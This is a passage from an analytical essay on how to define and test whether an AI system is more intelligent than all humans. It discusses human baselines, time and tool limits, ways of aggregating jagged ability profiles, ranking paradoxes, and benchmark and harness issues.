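Some critics reject the conclusion of Chen and colleagues. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that good results on benchmarks do not by themselves show general intelligence. Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, finds a tension in how Chen and colleagues use humans as a standard. They define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Critics say that some of these tasks involve moving a body, but Chen and colleagues dismiss that requirement as a bias in favour of humans. Story has a point, since someone who defines a standard by what humans can do needs a reason to leave some of it out.

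Comparing AI with individuals still makes sense when asking, as Chen and colleagues do, whether it has general intelligence. We think ordinary people have general intelligence, so a test that ordinary people fail can't be a test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat higher standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which many people don't reach. Neither comparison helps much in judging whether a system is ahead of all humans, because a system could meet both standards while thousands of people in each field were still better than it.

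The opposite choice makes sense for questions about power and danger. One reader of the 2025 post replied that a definition of AGI is useless if it includes most humans, because people with rare abilities do all the interesting things that humanity does. "All" is an exaggeration, but the reply is right about many dangers. To learn whether an AI system could break into a bank's computers, we need to compare it with the few people who could, not with the average adult, who couldn't do it at all.

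### Time limits

The comparison also depends on how much time the humans have. Ngo includes this in his definition, calling a system a $t$-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI would sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would found a startup or make new scientific discoveries. In 2023, he thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

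The time limit doesn't count the years of preparation before the task begins. A reader gave the example of the physicist Edward Witten, who could answer many questions about string theory in one second using intuitions that took him years to build. It is unclear whether such a question should count as a one-second task or one that takes a career. Ngo replied that it is unfair to pick exactly the questions that one expert has been studying. If the task is to spend a month on new research, he would give the person a month and require a one-month AGI to match the result. That works for research but not for an emergency, where we care about the answer a surgeon can give immediately, not how long she trained to be able to give it.

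Ngo limits the time people get but not the time the AI gets, so a system could be a one-hour AGI even if it took a week on each exam. This suits a question about what AI can do at all, but a rule about what AI can do in practice would need to limit the AI's time too.

To describe systems far beyond any individual, Ngo also specifies a number of people. A $(t, n)$-AGI beats any group of $n$ people working together for time $t$, and by superintelligence he usually means a (one year, 8 billion)-AGI. He thinks a year is enough because longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can nearly always be split into shorter pieces. But, as with the million copies of Ruth, extra people can't speed up steps that have to be done in order, so a smaller group with ten years might still do things that 8 billion people couldn't do in one year.

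### Tools and the moving target

What people can do depends as much on their tools as on their time. An engineer with a laptop can do calculations in a minute that once took a roomful of clerks a week. Genewein and colleagues note that better technology and education make people more capable, so any standard based on human performance changes over time. A system could outperform everyone one year and fall behind them the next without getting any worse.

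In the extreme case, no system could count as a superintelligence, because people could always match it by building one of their own. A simpler version of the problem arises if people may use the system being tested, because they can always submit its answers as their own. The system can then outperform them only by as much as their changes make those answers worse.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this regress by specifying the people, the time and the tools. By their definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a large corporation or a specialised research field. The system must also be at least ten times faster, so it would have at most a year to do what the experts did in ten.

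These limits are meant to prevent the group from building a superintelligence and using it. History supports this choice, since the real world had the same technology in 2010 and had no superintelligence by 2020. The experts would still have some powerful tools. For example, chess programs could beat the world champion in 2010, so at chess the AI system would have to beat those programs as well as the people using them.

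Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no date, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would count as a superintelligence if it did virtually everything about as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. In chess, for example, a grandmaster who overrules a modern program is more likely to spoil its move than to improve it, so the program does about as well without her.

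This could be a much higher bar than beating the experts of 2010, because people might be able to add something to an AI system long after it had overtaken any group of people working without it. But Genewein and colleagues reject the definition because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete once they could add nothing to a system's thinking. People would still be needed to get work out of the system that people find useful and worthwhile.

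Another weakness of the definition is that people can fail to improve on an AI system for reasons unrelated to its ability. If a hospital's doctors accept everything the system tells them, they and the system together will do exactly as well as the system alone, however bad it is. The comparison is informative only if the people know when to overrule the system. If they do, the comparison gives the hospital most of what it needs to know, because it shows whether a doctor who checks the system's work catches more errors than she introduces.

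Outperforming the experts of 2010 is a good milestone because the standard is fixed. It is less suitable as a test for deployment, because nobody will be choosing between an AI system and those experts. By 2040, a system might outperform any 50,000 of them and still do worse than an ordinary laboratory with 2040 equipment. A hospital should compare a new system with the staff and software it would otherwise use. If a ban is meant to stop systems that people could not keep under control, its drafters should compare a system with the people who would have to control it, equipped with whatever tools they will have by then, including other AI systems.

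## What "more intelligent" means when strengths are uneven

Even after a drafter chooses which people a system must surpass, the system may be better than them at some tasks and worse at others. Its ability profile, the list of its levels on separate abilities, is jagged if the gaps between its strong and weak abilities are large compared with people's. Calling such a system "more intelligent" requires deciding how far its strengths make up for its weaknesses.

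### Ahead on every task

Nobody has to make that decision when one side dominates the other. If $a_i$ is the system's score on task $i$ and $b_i$ is a person's, the system dominates that person when

$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad a_i > b_i \text{ for at least one } i.$$

Most pairs have no such winner. If two random people are compared on ten abilities that follow a bell curve, each with a correlation of 0.5 with every other, the chance that one of them is better at all ten is 2 in 11, or about 18%. For $n$ abilities the chance is $2/(n+1)$, so with a hundred abilities it falls to about 2%. A person and an AI system may have less in common than two people do. If each of the ten results were an independent coin toss, one side would win all ten in only 1 comparison out of 512.

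To dominate every human, a system has to match the best human at every task, because otherwise somebody beats it at something. The system in the earlier example, which scores 5 standard deviations above the human mean in each of the ten abilities, has a higher average than anyone. It still doesn't dominate about 23,000 of the world's 8 billion people, because each of them is better than it in at least one ability.

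The definition allows ties because of games such as tic-tac-toe, where even perfect play only draws. Yudkowsky, who allows ties for the same reason, grades performance separately within each domain:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Nobody could do better | A tic-tac-toe player that never makes a mistake |
| Strongly superhuman | Clearly better than every human | Today's best chess programs |
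| Weakly superhuman | Usually better than every human, and always better than most | A chess program that wins most games against the champion and all games against club players |
| Par-human | Similar to most humans, with some strengths and weaknesses | A program that wins about half its games against ordinary players |
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans | A program that loses to most people |

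His definition of superintelligence requires one of the top two grades in every domain, which is stricter than dominance. A system that matched the best human at everything except spelling, where it was slightly better, would dominate every human, but hardly anyone would call it a superintelligence.

Test-takers with equal scores can still differ in ability at the task being tested. In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced scores of 100% for their AI systems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players are equally good at the game because no better play is possible. But mathematics extends far beyond an olympiad paper, and the AI systems and the seven contestants may differ greatly in their ability to do the rest of it.

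### Combining the scores

When neither side dominates, people usually use an aggregation rule, a formula that converts an ability profile into one score. Suppose an office tests an AI system and a job applicant, Leila, on writing letters, keeping accounts and remembering what clients said last week.

| | Letters | Accounts | Remembering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
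| AI system | 98 | 96 | 25 | 73 | 62 |
| Leila | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For the geometric mean, the office multiplies the three scores together and takes the cube root, so one low score reduces the result much more. The system ranks above Leila on the arithmetic mean but below her on the geometric mean, though neither's scores have changed.

The right mean depends on the work. Suppose the scores are percentages of jobs done correctly. If the office has a hundred separate jobs of each kind, the system gets 219 right and Leila gets 210. But if every job needs all three skills, and mistakes in one are unrelated to mistakes in the others, the system gets 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.25, or about 24%, of jobs right, and Leila gets 34%. If the office can split the work, it should give Leila the remembering and the system everything else, and it doesn't need to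 know which of them is more intelligent to do so.

The ranking also depends on the weights. With an arithmetic mean, the system scores higher than Leila as long as remembering gets less than 37.5% of the weight and the other two skills split the rest equally.

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, rates AI systems by the arithmetic mean of their scores on ten abilities, which are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Its overall score was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4.

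*A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing a system's whole profile along with its total score, because a system that stored nothing, and so had a form of amnesia, could still score 90%. It also calls equal weights only one of many reasonable choices.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets a system make up for having no memory by being very good at mathematics. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent $p$:

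$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. Setting $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts. In the office example, Leila scores higher than the system when $p$ is below about 0.7. Fourati's combined measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

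| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*.)

The 16% depends largely on a technical choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the same formula gives about 39%, and with a floor of one trillionth it gives about 4%. No fact about GPT-5 determines which floor is right. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to improvements in the lowest scores. Raising the memory score from 0 to 30% would lift the arithmetic mean by only 3 points but the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

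How finely someone divides the abilities also matters. When Fourati recalculated GPT-5's reasoning score from its five parts with a geometric mean, it fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if each part counted equally, because GPT-5 had scored zero on one of them. Human scores would fall in the same way. Most people score zero at reading Welsh and at playing the oboe, so on a long enough list of skills nearly everyone's geometric mean would be zero.

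Fourati's argument is stronger for abilities that everything else relies on. He points out that reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a system without them may be held back in every area. But systems can sometimes work around a weakness. *A Definition of AGI* describes how people feed a model an entire codebase so that its large working memory makes up for its inability to store anything in long-term memory. The paper calls this inefficient and predicts that it will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. For a task that takes an afternoon, though, the large working memory does compensate, and a formula that ignored this would underrate the system.

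### How uneven AI is now

These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025. AI has improved enormously since then, but it is still uneven. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Yet in November 2026 the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score is the share of real paid freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's, so the model fell short on most of them.

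The contrast is a little less stark than it looks. Some of the mathematics came from models that companies had not released, so a single system may not be both this strong and this weak. A score of 41.3% may also be more than any one freelancer could achieve, because each project is judged against the work of its own specialist. The gap is closing quickly, since the best agent scored only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

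Lists of what humans still do better go out of date just as fast. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence mostly from 2023 to 2025 and found that people were better at staying reliable over long tasks, solving unfamiliar problems, knowing when they were wrong, learning from little data and acting in the physical world. One of its more durable examples was ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which the leading systems scored under 5% when it was released in 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

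Whether AI or humans do better on the same tasks can also depend on the time allowed. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the AI. Those agents are now old, but the example shows that an AI's strengths can be uneven across time limits as well as subjects.

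*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI's abilities will even out as it improves. The paper compares an AI model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with the model guessing across the spans between them. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Users similarly run into a model's weak spots more often than a simple average suggests. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the model more reliable, but it is still just as uneven because 80% of the distance is still on the long spans.

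This assumes that new knowledge is added without regard to where the gaps are. Developers can look for weak spots and train on them, which would even out the profile where they know to look. An uneven system can also still be better than people at everything. Suppose a human's knowledge were a bridge with 5-metre spans throughout. The original AI bridge would be worse in places, but the one with 1- and 4-metre spans would be better everywhere, even though it is just as uneven as the original.

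### Counting wins

We could count how many tests each side wins instead of averaging scores. We then wouldn't have to decide whether ten points in mathematics are worth ten points in law, but this method creates problems that also occur in elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each test as a voter and each AI model as a candidate.

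Majority comparisons can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case among three older models that answered questions on formal logic.

| | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

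Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one rival on two of the three measures and loses to the other on two, so no model is better than both others on most measures.

Ranking by total wins gets rid of the circle, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tests, in which the first two models tie for the lead. They then add a fourth model, which loses to the second on all nine tests but to the first on only six. This puts the second model ahead, even though both leaders and their results against each other are unchanged.

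The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. As Zhang and Hardt adapt his theorem, no rule that uses only the rankings on each test can meet all these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of results.
- No single test settles the overall ranking.
- A model that beats another on every test also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.

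Zhang and Hardt also studied 18 real benchmarks and found that the more their tests disagreed, the more an irrelevant change could alter the final ranking. This is a problem for anyone who wants to test intelligence in "virtually all domains", because that requires very different tests. But they measured the largest change they could produce, so an ordinary change might do much less. Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic because real results rarely take every possible form. If the models can be arranged on a line, for instance from small and fast to large and accurate, and each measure's scores peak at one point on that line and fall on both sides, then majority comparisons never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On a large set of exam questions, this held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked.

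Much of this doesn't matter for the claim that a system is more intelligent than all humans, because the claim requires only that the system comes first. A system that beats each person on most tests comes first even if the comparisons among people form a cycle. Arrow's theorem isn't a problem for dominance either, since a system that wins every test comes first under any rule that meets the third condition.

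### When neither side is ahead

So far, someone could always have chosen a formula and got an answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), gives a reason to think that the answer would sometimes be artificial. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose we think neither was. If they were equally creative, a very slightly more creative Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo. That doesn't seem right, so they aren't equal either.

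Many philosophers would call the two men incomparable. Chang disagrees, because Mozart was plainly more creative than a terrible painter, whom she names Talentlessi. We can imagine a series of painters, each very slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one tiny improvement along the way makes a painter impossible to compare with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. (John Broome, another philosopher, thinks such cases show only that words like "more creative" are vague.)

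An AI system that solves famous open problems but botches most freelance jobs might be on a par with a good engineer. If neither seems more intelligent, learning that the system is 1% better at geometry than we had thought wouldn't settle which one is. On Chang's view, the statement that the system is more intelligent than all humans would then be meaningful but false. A rule that allows deployment only if the statement is true would exclude the system, while a rule that bans deployment if it is true would let the system through. A committee could still choose weights for different abilities and rank the two, but that would be a policy decision, and the committee should say so rather than present the result as a measurement.

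### A rule with a margin and a coverage requirement

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* avoids a single average by requiring a clear lead in each family of tasks. As its formula for the margin $m$ sets out, a lead counts if it is large compared with the statistical error. The coverage is the share of the $N$ families in which the system has such a lead:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{m(F_i) \ge \zeta\}.$$

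The expression in braces counts as 1 if the margin in family $F_i$ reaches the threshold $\zeta$, for instance 2, and 0 otherwise. The highest level on the scale, AAI-5, requires a clear lead in every family, which makes the coverage 100%. It also requires a coverage of at least 95%, which on its own would let the system fall short in two of 40 families, but the paper acknowledges that this figure is only a reminder.

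Requiring a system to pass in 100% of families instead of 95% can greatly reduce its chance of passing. Suppose a system's true margin is 4 in each of 40 families, comfortably above the threshold, and measured margins vary by about 1 through chance. The system would pass in all 40 families about 40% of the time, and in at least 38 about 94% of the time. Requiring a pass in every family therefore fails many systems through bad luck, but allowing exceptions might excuse failures in the two families that someone cares about most.

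The formula also works poorly for ties. If the experts and the system both play perfect tic-tac-toe, the lead and the statistical error are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. A family made up of such games would block every system unless the drafters counted perfect play as a pass, as Yudkowsky does.

The average within a family can also hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a system leads experts by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, on 95 medical tasks and trails them by 0.3 on the other five. Its margin is above 4, so it passes easily, even though a hospital might care most about those five tasks. The drafters could split the family into smaller ones, but each would have fewer tasks and therefore a larger statistical error.

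### Why the extreme is clear

All these disputes disappear if the system dominates every human. Suppose that each task gets some positive weight $w_i$. The system's lead over any person in the weighted average is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

and no term in the sum is negative, while at least one is positive. So the system comes out ahead whichever weights anyone prefers. It is also ahead on the geometric mean, if all the scores are above zero. We don't even need scores with equal steps, because stretching or squeezing the scale of any test leaves the better performer on top. Someone who thinks that intelligence is mostly mathematics and someone who thinks that it is mostly tact would have to agree about this system, as long as both skills were on the list.

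If even one person beats the system at one task, we can rank that person above it by putting nearly all the weight on that task. A system is therefore ahead under every weighting only if it matches or beats everyone at every task.

In practice, people can agree that a system is more intelligent even if it doesn't lead on every task. Suppose a system leads the best human by 20 points on nine tasks and trails by 50 on the tenth. Its weighted average is higher unless the tenth task counts for more than about 29% of the total. People who disagree about the weights might still all accept that no task deserves more than a quarter, and they would then all rank the system first. This is a strong argument that "more intelligent than all humans" can be clear enough to use even when the system falls somewhat short of leading on everything. The argument fails when some people give great weight to an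 ability on which the system trails, as they might to a doctor's ability to recognise an emergency.

A rule can also avoid combining scores by requiring expert level on every task. Driving tests work this way in many places, where a learner who parks well still fails if she drives through a red light. A system passes if its weakest ability meets the bar, no matter how uneven its abilities are above it. Unevenness can delay the day when a system meets this standard, but the standard is still meaningful. The objection that intelligence has many dimensions therefore doesn't defeat Aguirre's definition of full AGI, which requires a system to match top experts at essentially all human cognitive tasks.

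The defence depends on a list of tasks, since Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Few people would mind leaving out games that reward a player only for copying Maria. They might well disagree about whether to leave out comforting a friend or judging a poem, because it isn't obvious that an AI system and a person would be doing the same task.

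### Whether decisions will wait

The extreme case is clear, but the important decisions may come before it. Gans's model suggests the last few weaknesses could take a long time to disappear. In the full version, the pylons fall at random, so some spans are always much longer than average. Suppose people do better than the AI on every span more than twice the initial average length. About 41% of tasks fall on those spans. If the AI's knowledge becomes twice as dense, the share drops to about 9%, and another doubling brings it down to 0.3%. The AI becomes better than people at nearly everything quite quickly, but a large enough space of tasks always has some long span where people still do better.

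In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may have to make consequential decisions before uncertainty about advanced AI resolves. They advise governments to set triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems being able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. A system could reach either point and still be worse than people at many other things. Anthropic is already part of the way to the second. In September 2026, it estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

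*A Definition of AGI* likewise notes that an AI able to engineer a pandemic, or one able to attack power grids, could arrive before an AI that matches a well-educated adult in every area. Companies are already deciding whether to release systems with uneven strengths. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the model fell short of professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the company could not have based its decision on the claim that the model was better than everyone at everything.

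Requiring dominance would therefore be cautious in a rule that permits deployment once a system meets the condition, but it would leave a large loophole in a rule that bans such systems. A developer could legally build a system that surpassed every living scientist and engineer by keeping it bad at an unrelated task, such as solving crosswords.

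## Whether people could test for it

Once a drafter has settled which abilities count, which people the system must surpass and how to combine the scores, somebody still has to run the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind would do this. The paper is about AGI, but the top of its scale comes close to "more intelligent than all humans".

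### A test in three steps

The plan divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on all eight.

Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks secret so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an outside body audits the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. If it beats 990 of 1,000 people at reasoning but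 only 400 at social cognition, it is at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 40th for social cognition. A system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real work.

In March 2026, much of this test did not yet exist. Good tasks were scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tasks for other faculties were already public. Burnell and colleagues also insist that a profile cannot replace testing the system on the job it will do. For example, a hospital would still need to test it on the hospital's own scans.

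### Why the scale stops at the 99th percentile

The best profile that Burnell and colleagues discuss in detail is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. Very few people would reach it, only about one in 100,000 if each faculty had a correlation of 0.5 with every other. But a system exactly at that level would still be far from beating all humans. If the sample represented everyone alive, about 80 million people would be better than the system at any given faculty.

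A stronger test would require the system to match the best person in the sample. Burnell and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but object that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. If scores follow a bell curve and the testers recruit 1,000 people, then in 95% of such samples the 99th percentile falls between 2.1 and 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best score falls between 2.7 and 4.1. The maximum depends on one person, and if that person had been ill that day, the system would only have had to match the runner-up. The average maximum also rises with sample size, from about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 people to 3.9 for 10,000, so a developer could make the test easier by recruiting fewer people.

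The best performer in a sample of 1,000 people is still far from the best alive. Someone picked at random has a 1 in 1,001 chance of beating everyone in the sample, so about 8 million people worldwide could do it. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about a system at the top of the scale.

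In chess, a match against the champion avoids this problem, but there is no world championship in metacognition.

Tests can also have a ceiling effect, where the best test-takers get nearly everything right, so their scores don't show who is better. Harder questions help, but they can't remove the ceiling from a score based on comparison with other people. An IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches. If a publisher tries out a test on 2,000 people, there is only about a 6% chance that any of them is at that level, so a score of 160 relies on extrapolating beyond the data. An IQ of 250 would correspond to one person in 10²³, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. If an AI system were given that score, we could conclude only that it had beaten everyone tested.

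Percentiles have the same ceiling, so a system slightly better than everyone in the sample and one a thousand times better would have identical profiles. To show that a system "greatly exceeds" humans, testers would have to use a measure that isn't defined relative to human performance, such as errors per thousand scans.

### Who the humans were in past claims

Researchers have claimed superhuman results for years, and others have checked the human scores used for comparison. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of understanding English. Humans had fallen to eighth place on its leaderboard, but on almost all the tests they had answered only a small share of the questions given to the programs. In the worst case, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100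 questions, or 3% of the total. They got 89% right, and one of the best programs got 92.4%. With only 100 questions, luck can easily move a score by 6 points in either direction, so the program may not have been ahead.

Some of the people earned as little as $3.60 an hour, which gave them little reason to try hard. Some of the official answers were also wrong. For example, one passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key says it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader loses a mark on that question, while a program trained on similar questions can pick up patterns in the key without understanding the passage. Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown these programs to be superhuman, or people to be better than the programs.

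Those programs are long obsolete, but human scores are still poorly reported. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images. They found no human baseline in 52. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit.

They then showed how much such details matter by testing people and 20 AI models on the same 960 questions. People who glimpsed each image for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question got 67% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81%. Thirteen of the models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those with unlimited time. Someone could truthfully report either count of models, and a reader who didn't know the viewing time couldn't tell which to expect.

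Kang and colleagues recommend unlimited viewing as the standard, but they don't regard the resulting scores as the limit of what people can do. On one test of finding small details, their participants scored 61% at best, compared with a published human score of 99%. The formats differed somewhat, and the participants couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see.

A human score can also combine the successes of different people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the claim that humans can solve 100% of *ARC-AGI-2*, the set of visual puzzles, means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. Margondai and colleagues report that 62% of individual attempts succeeded. The 100% figure is close to a per-task human best, though from a small group of ordinary people, and 62% is closer to what one person would get.

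People can score surprisingly low even on tasks that look easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), four people tried each of 315 puzzles that were meant to be simple, and they averaged 80.3%. The researchers then discarded every puzzle that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others. This selection alone raised the human baseline to 90.8% on the 136 puzzles that remained.

Other comparisons put the experts at a disadvantage. Margondai and colleagues describe an AI system that correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 unusually hard medical cases. The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged 20%, but they were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them search the internet or talk to colleagues. A hospital would learn more from a comparison with specialists working as they normally do.

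Most of these faults are easy to fix. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under it, developers should state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, and how the human and AI test conditions differed. A regulator could require the same details from anyone who claims a system is superhuman. The claim would apply only to people like those tested, but officials would know who had been tested.

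### The model or everything around it

The result also depends on what counts as the system being tested. *ARC-AGI-3*, a test released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it did so only with a special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

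The two setups use different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how much this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, and once the record of the game grew too long, it deleted the oldest part. The model was like a chess player who has a list of recent moves but forgets her plan every time she touches a piece. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

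OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but its explanation is convincing. The organisation behind the test also had a good reason for its choice. According to The Decoder, it replied that a standard setup without any one company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. The organisation now publishes both results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores from 17.5% to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers asked for. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

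None of these scores is the single correct one, because the standard harness is better for comparing companies and the adapted one is better for predicting what customers will get. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts work. They admit that this is rather like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a task measures. A question about a historical date, for example, tests memory only if the system can't look up the answer. They argue that, at the very least, the people in the comparison should have the same tools.

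A permissive rule should therefore apply to the exact system that a company plans to release. A ban should cover more than that system, because other people can build a better harness after the release. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed a freely available model to run on a single graphics card and had it save what it learned about each game in files it could consult later. The resulting system scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard for *ARC-AGI-3*. The leaderboard uses different games, so the score is not evidence that the model is better than Astra. But a regulator who had tested only the bare model might have badly underestimated what it could do.

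Even a score of 100% doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra beat all humans. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it. Astra needed about half that many on average and still scored 98.6% in that run, so the score has a ceiling not far above ordinary human performance and doesn't measure how Astra compares with the best players. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

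### When people can recognise better work

Even with better baselines and clearer boundaries, a test works only if someone can tell whose work is better. That is harder to judge for some kinds of work than for others.

| Work | How people find out who did better | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and similar games | The rules decide who won | The result covers only that game |
| Computer-checked proofs | A program checks every step | People must confirm that the proof is of the right statement |
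| Forecasts | People wait and see | It takes many forecasts and sometimes many years |
| Reports, designs and other professional work | Experienced people compare the results | They disagree, and may miss what makes one better |
| Policy and ethics | People argue about it | They may understand less than the system does |

In some areas, people can recognise work far beyond their own. A beginner can see that a chess program has won without understanding its moves. People can also know that a computer-checked proof is correct before anyone understands why it works, which is one reason to take AI's recent results in mathematics seriously.

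Forecasts also allow this, but slowly. If one forecaster answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another 70%, and their errors are unrelated, each needs to answer roughly 600 questions before luck becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. That is feasible for next week's weather but not for the effects of pension reforms, because a government passes few of them and their results take decades to appear.

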